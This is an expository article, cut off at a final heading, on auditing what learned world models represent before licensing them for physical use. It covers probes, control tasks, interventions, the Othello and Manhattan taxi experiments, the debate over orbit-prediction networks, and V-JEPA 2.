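# Auditing what a world model has learned before licensing it for physical use

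## World models, licences and internal audits

A world model is a learned system that represents an environment and predicts how it will change, often in response to actions. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that a software agent could learn to act entirely inside a simulation generated by its own neural network, and interest then grew quickly.

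The term "world model" is still loosely defined. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, a world model is a learned function from the current state and an action to the next state, together with a predictor of reward. In the broad sense, it is a general-purpose simulator that can be used to answer what-if questions. The definition above covers both.

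Some of these systems will drive vehicles or move machinery, and some will help to certify other systems that do. Such uses often need a licence, which here means any official permission required before physical use, such as type approval for a vehicle design or authorisation to run it without a driver. The licensing authority can watch how the system behaves in tests. It could also carry out an internal audit, which means examining the numbers inside the world model to check whether they track the physical situation ("internal" refers to the model, not to the company that built it). An internal audit is useful because a licence covers more situations than anyone has tested. If a car stopped in time on every test run because its model tracks speed and grip, it is more likely to stop in time on a new road than if the model had picked up some regularity of the test track.

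### Scenes, simulations and plans

Fei-Fei Li, who co-authored the Stanford brief and runs a company that sells world models, sorts these models into three categories by purpose. Zhang and colleagues adopt her categories.

A renderer generates scenes, usually as images or video from some viewpoint. An architect can use one to picture a hospital wing before anyone builds it. Developers optimise renderers to produce plausible output, so a convincing picture is poor evidence of how people or materials would behave in the building.

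A simulator models the underlying state and physics of a place so that engineers can train or test another system, such as a warehouse robot, inside it.

A planner uses a goal and a machine's observations to choose the machine's next action and predict what that action will lead to.

The same mistake in a world model does different damage depending on whether the model is used as a renderer, a simulator or a planner. In a renderer for films, it hardly matters. In a simulator, it affects every system trained or tested there. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain, so a car learns to drive too fast and then scores well because it is tested in the same faulty simulator. In a planner, the mistake directly affects how the machine moves. Single networks increasingly do all three jobs, so an auditor has to start from the use the licence would permit,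 not the model's label.

### The parts of a world model

In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a common toolkit for inspecting world models of different designs. They found that they could describe every design as an encoder, a transition (more often called a dynamics model) and some optional outputs, of which the decoder matters most here.

In a simple example, a cart rolls along a straight warehouse aisle under an overhead camera. Its physical state is two numbers, position and speed. The world model receives only camera frames and a record of the motor commands, not the position or speed.

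The encoder turns the frames and commands into a latent state, the vector of internal numbers in which the model summarises the situation it has observed. A single frame shows where the cart is but not how fast it is moving, so the encoder has to combine several. The dynamics model takes the latent state and the next motor command and computes the next latent state. A decoder, if the model has one, turns a latent state back into a picture. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the two essential parts as

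$$z_t = h(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t)$$

where $x$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions and $z$ for the latent state, $h$ is the encoder, $\hat f$ is the dynamics model, and the hat on $z$ marks a prediction.

Suppose the cart is 2.0 metres along the aisle and rolling freely at 0.5 metres per second. One second later it should be at 2.5 metres, and a decoder should draw it there. To predict further ahead, the model feeds its predicted latent state back into the dynamics model and repeats. This multi-step prediction is called a rollout. Errors can build up during a rollout because no new camera frames arrive to correct them.

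The numbers in $z$ are unlabelled. There may be hundreds of them, and none has to correspond to speed. If the model has a decoder, an inspector can at least look at the picture it produces from $z$. DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns by practising inside its own world model, has a decoder and trains partly by reconstructing what it observed. TD-MPC2, a rival design, has no decoder, as *VIGOR* (2026) notes in comparing the two. I-JEPA also lacks one. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that learns by predicting a latent representation of missing or future input instead of its pixels. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA for robot control, also learns without reconstructing its input.

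Even when a world model has a decoder, the planner may not use the decoded images. *LaLa-World* (2026) lists the main ways planners use a world model, and they rely largely on latent states. PlaNet searches for good action sequences in latent space. The Dreamer systems train a controller on imagined rollouts. Several newer systems encode a photograph of the goal and search for the actions whose predicted latent state ends up nearest to that encoding. If the latent states encode the cart's position wrongly, the cart will go to the wrong place, however sharp the decoded video looks.

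### Causal structure, and two things called "intervention"

Causal structure means which quantities influence which others, and how. Knowing it lets someone predict the effect of changing one of them, but a model can make predictions from past records without knowing all of this. Zou (2026) gives an example in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but safety assurance often has to establish how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates and the rest of the system has to cope.

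The gap between the two is easy to produce. Suppose all the training data comes from human drivers, who slow down in fog. A model could learn that fog goes with low speed and then predict that a car entering a fog bank will slow down. That prediction is accurate for the recorded drivers but wrong for an automated car with no rule about fog, because the recorded cars slowed down only when their drivers responded to the fog.

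Researchers use the word "intervention" for two quite different operations, and an audit needs both.

A world intervention is an action or change someone makes in the environment, such as pressing the brake, loading the cart with bricks or wetting the road. It shows how the world responds.

An activation intervention is a deliberate change to the model's internal numbers (its activations) to see whether the output changes as expected. The auditor keeps the camera frames the same and changes the part of the latent state that encodes the cart's speed, so that it represents 1.0 metres per second instead of 0.5. If the model relies on that encoding, its forecast for one second ahead should move from 2.5 metres to 3.0. The result shows how the model computes its forecast but gives no evidence that a real cart would behave that way.

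Giving the model a different action as input is a third operation, easily confused with the other two. The model then forecasts what a world intervention would do, but someone still has to carry out the action, in reality or in a trusted simulator, to check the forecast.

### Reading a latent state with a probe

To change the encoded speed, an auditor first has to find it. The usual instrument is a probe, a small separate model that learns to read a known quantity from a frozen model's internal numbers. "Frozen" means that fitting the probe alters nothing in the model under inspection. The simplest version is the linear probe:

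$$y = Wz + b$$

For the cart, $z$ is the latent state, $y$ is the probe's estimate of the speed, $W$ is a row of weights with one entry for each number in $z$, and $b$ is a constant. The auditor records many runs with a speedometer attached, picks the $W$ and $b$ that best fit the measured speeds on some of the runs, and scores the probe on the others.

The score is usually R-squared. With $v_i$ for the measured speeds, $y_i$ for the probe's readings and $\bar v$ for the average measured speed,

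$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

Suppose three runs have speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second and the probe reads 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8. The squared errors add up to 0.08, and the squared deviations of the true speeds from their average add up to 2, so R-squared is 1 − 0.08/2 = 0.96. A probe that reads 2 every time scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

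Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, ran probes like this on a network that generates highway manoeuvres for testing driving systems. Its encoder compresses each manoeuvre into ten numbers. A linear probe recovered the starting speed from those numbers with an R-squared of 0.94 and the final sideways position with 0.96. For the duration of the manoeuvre's last phase, the linear probe reached only 0.11, while a small neural network used in its place reached 0.66. The ten numbers therefore contained a good part of the timing information, but in a nonlinear form that a weighted sum could not recover.

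### Did the probe do the learning?

A stronger probe, if it is flexible enough and has enough data, might learn the task itself, in which case its high score would reveal little about the model.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a check for this in language models. Their probes read parts of speech (45 tags, such as noun and verb) from the internal numbers of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared. These tags reflect no grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

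A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could memorise nearly all the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, so fixing the problem need not mean giving up nonlinear probes.

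A control probe for a physical quantity needs labels that change over time as the real ones do, since speed, for example, changes smoothly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained its control probes on labels whose whole trajectories had been swapped between sequences. Its experiments used small networks on symbolic sequence tasks, but the method would carry over to physical quantities. On the parity task (is the count so far odd or even?), the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, about chance, while the real probes got at least 99.97%. For a driving model, an auditor could swap whole speed records between drives and check that the probe's score falls sharply.

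Control tasks rely on random labels to isolate the probe's contribution, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents evidence that they don't fully do so. Accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a randomly initialised network replaced the trained one, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. It makes sense to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network too, as Hewitt and Liang recommend.

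Mammen and colleagues add a comparison that seems especially useful for physical data. They fit the same probes to a purely statistical compression of each manoeuvre. They reason that any summary that preserves the data well will preserve the starting speed, whether or not a network learned anything about driving.

### From readable to used: the Othello experiment

Even a probe with good controls can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made testing for that use familiar with an experiment in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to continue transcripts of the board game Othello. Its training data contained only sequences of moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules.

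After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation didn't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues also trained the model without any games that began with one of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of the game tree, and the error rate on the test games was still 0.02%.

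They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, but nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same nonlinear probes stayed above 25%, so the probes alone don't explain the low error rate.

The researchers then adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per case on average, compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the edit, so the network was using its internal board to predict moves. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which is hard to explain if the network was looking up remembered games.

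Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, revisited the failed linear probes and found that they had failed because of their labels. The network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", which swap every turn, rather than as black and white. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer could flip a square. A low probe score can therefore mean that the auditor chose the wrong labels. They also found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. It probably has shortcuts for crowded boards, so evidence from the opening that the network uses its board representation may not hold in the same form at the end.

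Othello is an easy case because it has only 64 squares and exact rules, and a short program can compute the right answer. In world models of physical things, a probe can miss a property that the model uses correctly, or accurately read one that the model uses wrongly. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. In one model, a linear probe found little trace of drag while the finger was in contact with the object (R-squared 0.12). It did better on free glides but still fell well short of what the observations allowed. Yet the glide distances the model forecast decreased with drag at almost exactly the true rate. Another version, whose training targets included the hidden quantities, gave a nearly perfect reading of drag on the same glides, but it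 wrongly forecast longer glides as drag increased.

That second model should worry a regulator because it is roughly what a developer might produce after learning which quantities the auditor will probe. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports a milder case, in which training with physical targets raised a probe's R-squared from 0.74 to 0.87 on a simulated cube-handling task. The paper sensibly treats that score as a measure of readability, not as independent validation.

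Models with similar probe scores can also perform very differently. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared four variants of LeWM on a simulated block-pushing task. The variants' probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in R-squared, but their success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The planner picks actions by the distance between a predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. All four variants held much the same information, but some arranged it in a way that made latent distance a poor guide to real progress.

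### Three questions for an audit

These results suggest that an internal audit should ask three separate questions about each physical quantity that matters for the licensed use:

1. Is the quantity represented in the latent state? Probes answer this, with control tasks and an untrained network for comparison.
2. Does the model use it? Activation interventions answer this, along with checks on whether forecasts shift when the quantity does.
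3. Does it evolve correctly? Here the auditor compares rollouts with what the real system does under the same actions, including actions that are rare in the training data.

A good answer to the first question doesn't settle the third. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider simulated a cart with a pole to swing up and balance, used its true physical state as the latent state, and added noise only to the dynamics. The probes' R-squared stayed at 1 while the controller's reward fell. They reserve the word "faithful" for a model whose latent state keeps the physical state and also evolves as the real system does under the same actions. The forecasts of the model with the backwards drag did depend on drag, so a good answer to the second question doesn't settle the third either.

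This kind of audit is a proposal that combines research methods mostly developed for other purposes. No regulator appears to require one, and Zhang and colleagues judge that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for assessing a world model in safety-critical use. The closest precedent is a five-layer protocol by Mammen and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Mercedes-Benz. It starts with probes and statistical baselines, followed by an analysis of the decoder and latent interventions, and then checks the generated manoeuvres against physical limits such as tyre grip. The protocol covers the first two questions well but the third only in part, because their main test model generates a whole manoeuvre at once, with no step at which a driver or controller could act and the model would have to predict what follows.

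## Good predictions from a wrong model of streets and orbits

A network can predict ordinary cases almost perfectly while its model of what produces them is wrong. Two experiments led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard University show this, one with taxi routes and one with planets. The researchers knew the exact rules of both worlds, so they could check each network's model against them. The second experiment started a dispute over whether the check itself had damaged the model.

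### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) computed routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, using a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained transformers on only these sequences, without the map, to predict the next direction.

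The three training sets were 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million "noisy" shortest routes (computed after randomly altering the street lengths to imitate traffic), and 91 million random walks through the streets. The best network for the first set had 89 million parameters, and the best for each of the other two had 1.5 billion.

All three networks did well on these tests. For origin-destination pairs absent from training, they produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Their top choice for the next turn was nearly always legal. A linear probe read the current intersection from the last layer with at least 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues had also checked for legal next moves and probed for the state in their work on Othello.

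The rate of legal next moves can be nearly worthless as evidence of what a model has learned. Vafa and colleagues describe a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, on which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A tester has to look many moves ahead to detect the program's failure to track the board.

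### Same place, same future

For the taxi networks, the state is the current intersection and the destination, because nothing else about the ride so far affects which turns are legal from then on. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going east and then north, the other by going north and then east. A network with a correct map must allow exactly the same continuations for both.

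The compression test checks this by taking two histories that end in the same state and looking for a continuation that the network accepts after one and rejects after the other. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal from only one of them. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that such continuations exist, although the shortest one may be many steps long.

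Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and $\hat B$ the corresponding set according to the network. Let $D$ and $\hat D$ be the full sets, including the longer continuations. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|}$$

Precision is the share of the network's predicted differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it predicts. The compression test compares two histories that lead to the same state, so any difference the network predicts between them is wrong. A pair scores 1 if the network treats both histories alike and 0 if it doesn't. The test is strict because a single inconsistent continuation gives the pair a 0.

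The table gives the main results and the effect of detours, which the next paragraphs explain. A perfect map would score 1.00 on every line.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe reads current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
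| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

When two histories ended in the same state, the network trained on shortest routes treated them alike only about one time in ten. The network trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it still treated histories that ended in the same state as different half the time.

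### Detours and flyovers

To test whether this mattered in practice, the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a valid route to the destination. Replacing 1% of turns cut the first network's success rate from 99% to 69%.

This drop suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route. The training routes in this set average roughly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two rides in three would meet none, which is close to the share that succeeded.

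The random-walk network did far better, completing 74% of its routes even when three in four turns were imposed on it. Network size can't explain this, since the noisy-route network was just as large and failed almost as soon as detours began. The random-walk network had more training data, but the more likely reason seems to be that its data included taxis in places where no sensible driver would be.

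Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm kept every intersection at its true location and added a false street only when real streets could not account for a generated route. The resulting map has streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers to exist. As a control, the team took correct routes and relabelled turns at random at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random mistakes on top of a good map do not fully explain the network's errors.

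The same tests separated two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. Both did well on legal moves and probes. The network trained on synthetic games also passed the new tests, and it played almost perfectly even when someone else chose some of its moves. The network trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed as soon as a move was forced on it. This second network is the more worrying precedent for driving, because records of human driving also come from experts who rarely get into strange positions.

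### What later work made of the taxi networks

The low scores of 2024 depended on how the networks were built and trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 thin layers instead of 12 wide ones, because deeper transformers are better at keeping track of a changing state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks to predict several turns ahead and reports better compression and robustness to detours, though its detours replaced only 1% of turns. These papers changed the architecture or the training as well as the method under study, so their scores can't be compared directly with the original ones.

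One objection to the tests is that their results can depend on the cut-off for what counts as an accepted turn. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes searching for adversarial sequences instead, which avoids sensitive cut-offs.

The most informative follow-up, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), examined the inside of a taxi network to find out why it fails. It attributes the failures to the network losing track of its position in unusual states, such as those deep into a ride with the destination still far away. To test this, the researchers kept pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination farther away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, and illegal moves became more frequent, but a decoder still placed both routes at the correct shared intersection in 99.8% of conditions.

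So the network's map may be better than the drawing with the flyovers suggests, and much of the trouble may lie in how the network locates itself on that map. In the same paper, a remedy for these localisation errors raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success under severe detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, though many failures remained. The 99.8% figure matters most for an audit because it shows that the location could be read almost every time, including in conditions where the network's behaviour had broken down.

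### Planets, and a test that retrains the network

Physical systems, unlike street maps, don't have a finite list of states. For their next experiment, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied orbits. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let him predict positions very well. Isaac Newton's laws explained why the orbits are ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry couldn't solve. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits is more like Kepler's description or Newton's laws.

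A 109-million-parameter transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets, predicted the planets' next positions with an R-squared above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

The researchers developed the inductive bias probe to find out what the network had learned. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data allow several. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one retrains the network.

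1. The tester names the state that the network ought to track. For orbits, this is the planet's relative position and velocity and the masses.
2. The tester invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. Here there were 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and each answer was a randomly weighted sum of the state's six numbers.
3. A separate copy of the network learns each task by fine-tuning, which means further training that adjusts the network's own weights.
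4. All the copies make predictions for the same new orbits.
5. The tester compares these predictions for pairs of orbits. Two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer from each copy, and two orbits in different states should usually get different answers.

With $\hat m_k(x)$ for the prediction of the copy trained on task $k$, the similarity of two inputs is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\big(\hat m_k(x_i) - \hat m_k(x_j)\big)^2$$

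The researchers compute the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from the state, its similarities should match the oracle's.

Suppose two video clips of the warehouse cart both end with it at 2.0 metres and moving at 0.5 metres per second, but one clip is brighter. Someone then fine-tunes the model on a few examples of a new quantity, such as the cart's stopping distance. If the model then predicts different values for the two clips, it is extrapolating from something other than position and speed.

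Because this method compares only outputs, it doesn't matter how the network encodes the state. A poor choice of labels, which made the first linear probes on Othello fail, can't spoil the result.

The orbit network did badly. Its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with simpler systems of two bodies of similar mass, and then also let the copies see part of each test orbit during fine-tuning, but the result was still poor.

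### Five laws of gravity

The next test was more direct. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The team first fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the planets of our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions for new points. They did this for five samples of points, which they call galaxies.

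| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos\left(\sin\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance. The search was able to find the right answer, since it found Newton's law all five times with an oracle that used the true state and the two most similar training cases.

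Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, the five galaxies are five random draws of 1,000 points from a single test set. When draws from one population give such different formulas, the simplest explanation is that the predictions follow no short formula and the search returned whatever happened to fit. The result is still damaging for the fine-tuned network, since it is evidence of one bad set of predictions.

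Their Othello results give a better idea of what a network keeps when it doesn't keep the whole state. Different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and fine-tuned networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike when their legal moves matched. One network, whose original training had rewarded only legal moves, often got pieces wrong when reconstructing the board, but in ways that left the legal moves correct.

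A network can score low on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something useful from its original training. On one of the probe's two measures, whether a network gives the same answer for the same board, the trained Othello transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one 0.708. But when both were fine-tuned on a larger dataset to identify which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

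### Did the test damage the model?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the structure Vafa's team was looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but kept its weights frozen and used a linear probe to read the force from an inner layer. The probe used the same weights at every time step so that it couldn't learn the physics itself, a concern that also led Hewitt and Liang to devise control tasks.

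They tested several methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |

The figure of 0.05 has a wide spread (plus or minus 0.35). For Jupiter, the correlation after fine-tuning was about −0.9, which amounts to repulsive gravity.

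Internò and colleagues then found that fine-tuning had mostly changed the network's deeper layers. In the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They call this erasure, which seems a strong word for a fall of 0.15. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could fit the examples without keeping its more general physics.

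Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulated supernova, none of the networks tested had learned to predict the explosion well, and the frozen probes reached correlations of about 0.2 at best. After full fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71 and the average error fell from 140% to 18%. An auditor who saw only the fine-tuned result would credit the original network with physics that it had learned during the test.

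These are good reasons to distrust fine-tuning as a measuring instrument, but they don't overturn the 2025 results. First, Internò and colleagues used harsher fine-tuning. They list a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.001, whereas Vafa's team had tried rates up to 0.0005 for the solar-system test and settled on 0.0002. A rate five times higher is likely to do more damage. Second, the complaint about narrow data fits only part of the original work. Every star had the same mass in the solar-system test, but the formulas in the table of five samples came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied stars.

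The frozen probe's success needs some qualification too. Internò and colleagues derive a limit on how badly such a probe can do:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|W h_t - \Delta s_t|^2 \;\le\; C_1\,\epsilon + C_2 K^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + O(\Delta t^4)$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's internal numbers, $\Delta s_t$ is the change in the physical quantity, $\epsilon$ is the network's prediction error, and $K$ measures how far the quantity departs from a straight-line function of the state. The other terms are constants, the spread of the states and a small error from the time step. If $\epsilon$ and $K$ are both small, the probe must succeed, however the network makes its predictions. In one of the fluid simulations, the probe recovered internal energy as 1.48 times pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. Pressure was one of the network's inputs, so this result adds little to the fact that the network predicted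 well.

The correlation of 0.91 is more interesting because gravity is far from a linear function of position. But the best formula recovered from the probe is only partly Newton's, with a $1/r^2$ term plus a remainder made of sines. A simpler candidate, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, increases with distance. In the real solar system, the correlation for Venus dropped to about 0.4, and the average error for Uranus was about 70%.

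### A network that resembles Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and attribute the failure to three design choices.

The first is how Vafa's team fed positions to the network. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector. Neighbouring bins therefore started out as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn which bins lie close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had only partly learned this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R-squared of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Computing $1/r^2$ is hard for a network that can't place a planet accurately. Using fewer bins or entering the coordinates as plain numbers would have helped.

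A second problem with plain numbers is that small errors build up during a rollout until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to handle its own slightly wrong predictions. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers outperformed those that used bins at every training set size.

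Even then, Newton's law did not appear. That took a third change, which was to limit how much of the past the network could use. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newtonian motion approximately follows

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. The two latest positions and the force are all that one needs. When Liu and colleagues restricted a network to two positions, linear probes read the force from it with an R-squared of about 0.999. When they allowed it 100 positions, the figure was about 0.9, and the probes instead found the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). With a long history available, the network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to past positions and continue the curve, much as Kepler might have done.

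The Kepler-like network also predicted better over long stretches, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two on accuracy alone would pick the one that hadn't learned Newton's law. Liu doesn't regard that as a failure in itself, and points out in a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that people can predict where a ball will land without knowing any mechanics.

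The difference between fitting a curve and calculating the force matters if the orbit might change. If a spacecraft fires its engine, most of its last 100 positions lie on an ellipse it has left, so a method that fits a curve to all of them will predict poorly for a while. A method that works from the latest positions and the force recovers almost at once. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Liu and colleagues say they only speculate that the Newtonian network would generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

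Their remedy also relies on an easier problem than the original, because every planet in their simulations orbits the same star. Two positions are enough to determine a planet's location and speed, but not its star's mass. In the Vafa team's data, the stars ranged from half the sun's mass to five times that, so a network limited to two positions could not have computed the force.

### How much of this is a real disagreement

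A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R-squared of at most 0.83 (the square of 0.91). That is roughly comparable to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for force in their Kepler-like network, and far below the 0.999 of the Newtonian one. The frozen-probe result from Internò and colleagues may therefore be what one would expect from a network that predicts orbits well without computing gravity exactly. This is only a plausible reading, because the networks and test sets differ so much.

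The teams also measured different things. Internò and colleagues measured what someone can read from a network as it stands, while Vafa's team measured what a network does after learning a new task from a few examples. Force can be roughly readable from the original network even if it plays no part in how the network handles the new task. The real disagreement is over whether the failure of the fine-tuned copies shows that the original contained no physics, an inference that now looks unsafe. Inferring that a network uses force because force can be read from it is no better supported, because none of the three teams changed the encoded force or distance in an orbit network to see whether the predicted path would bend accordingly.

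The auditor should therefore examine the exact version of the model that will go into use, with its weights frozen. If the developer later fine-tunes that model for a new vehicle or city, the earlier findings no longer hold and the auditor has to repeat the examination. The collapse that Internò and colleagues measured is then more than an artefact of the test, because ordinary product development would cause the same kind of damage. In that case, an inductive bias probe is a reasonable extra test if the auditor uses the developer's own fine-tuning settings.

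The size of the error matters more than the correlation. Few engineers would accept a braking system whose estimate of tyre grip correlated at 0.91 with the true value but was off by a quarter on average.

The taxi experiments suggest a test that needs no access to the model's internal numbers. Vafa's team developed compression and distinction for worlds with a finite list of states and known rules, and left richer worlds to future work, but an auditor could try a rough version with a vehicle. A test driver could bring a car to the same position and speed on the same wet surface in two ways, one with gentle braking and one with a swerve, and the auditor could compare the model's forecasts from there. If the forecasts differ by more than the remaining differences between the two runs can explain, the model is using something from the past that has no bearing on the future. The auditor should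 include histories that a good driver would seldom produce, since the taxi networks performed almost perfectly until some turns were chosen for them.

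## Finding physical quantities inside the video model V-JEPA 2

The taxi and orbit networks received compass directions and coordinates. A world model in a car or a robot usually starts from camera images and has to derive positions and speeds itself. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models from Meta, works this way. Like I-JEPA, it is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, with an encoder for video clips and a predictor that fills in the latent numbers for hidden parts of a clip. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) searched the frozen encoder for speed, direction of motion and signs that a scene is physically impossible. They could read all three, but reading one well was weak evidence about the others.

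### Surprise as a test of physics

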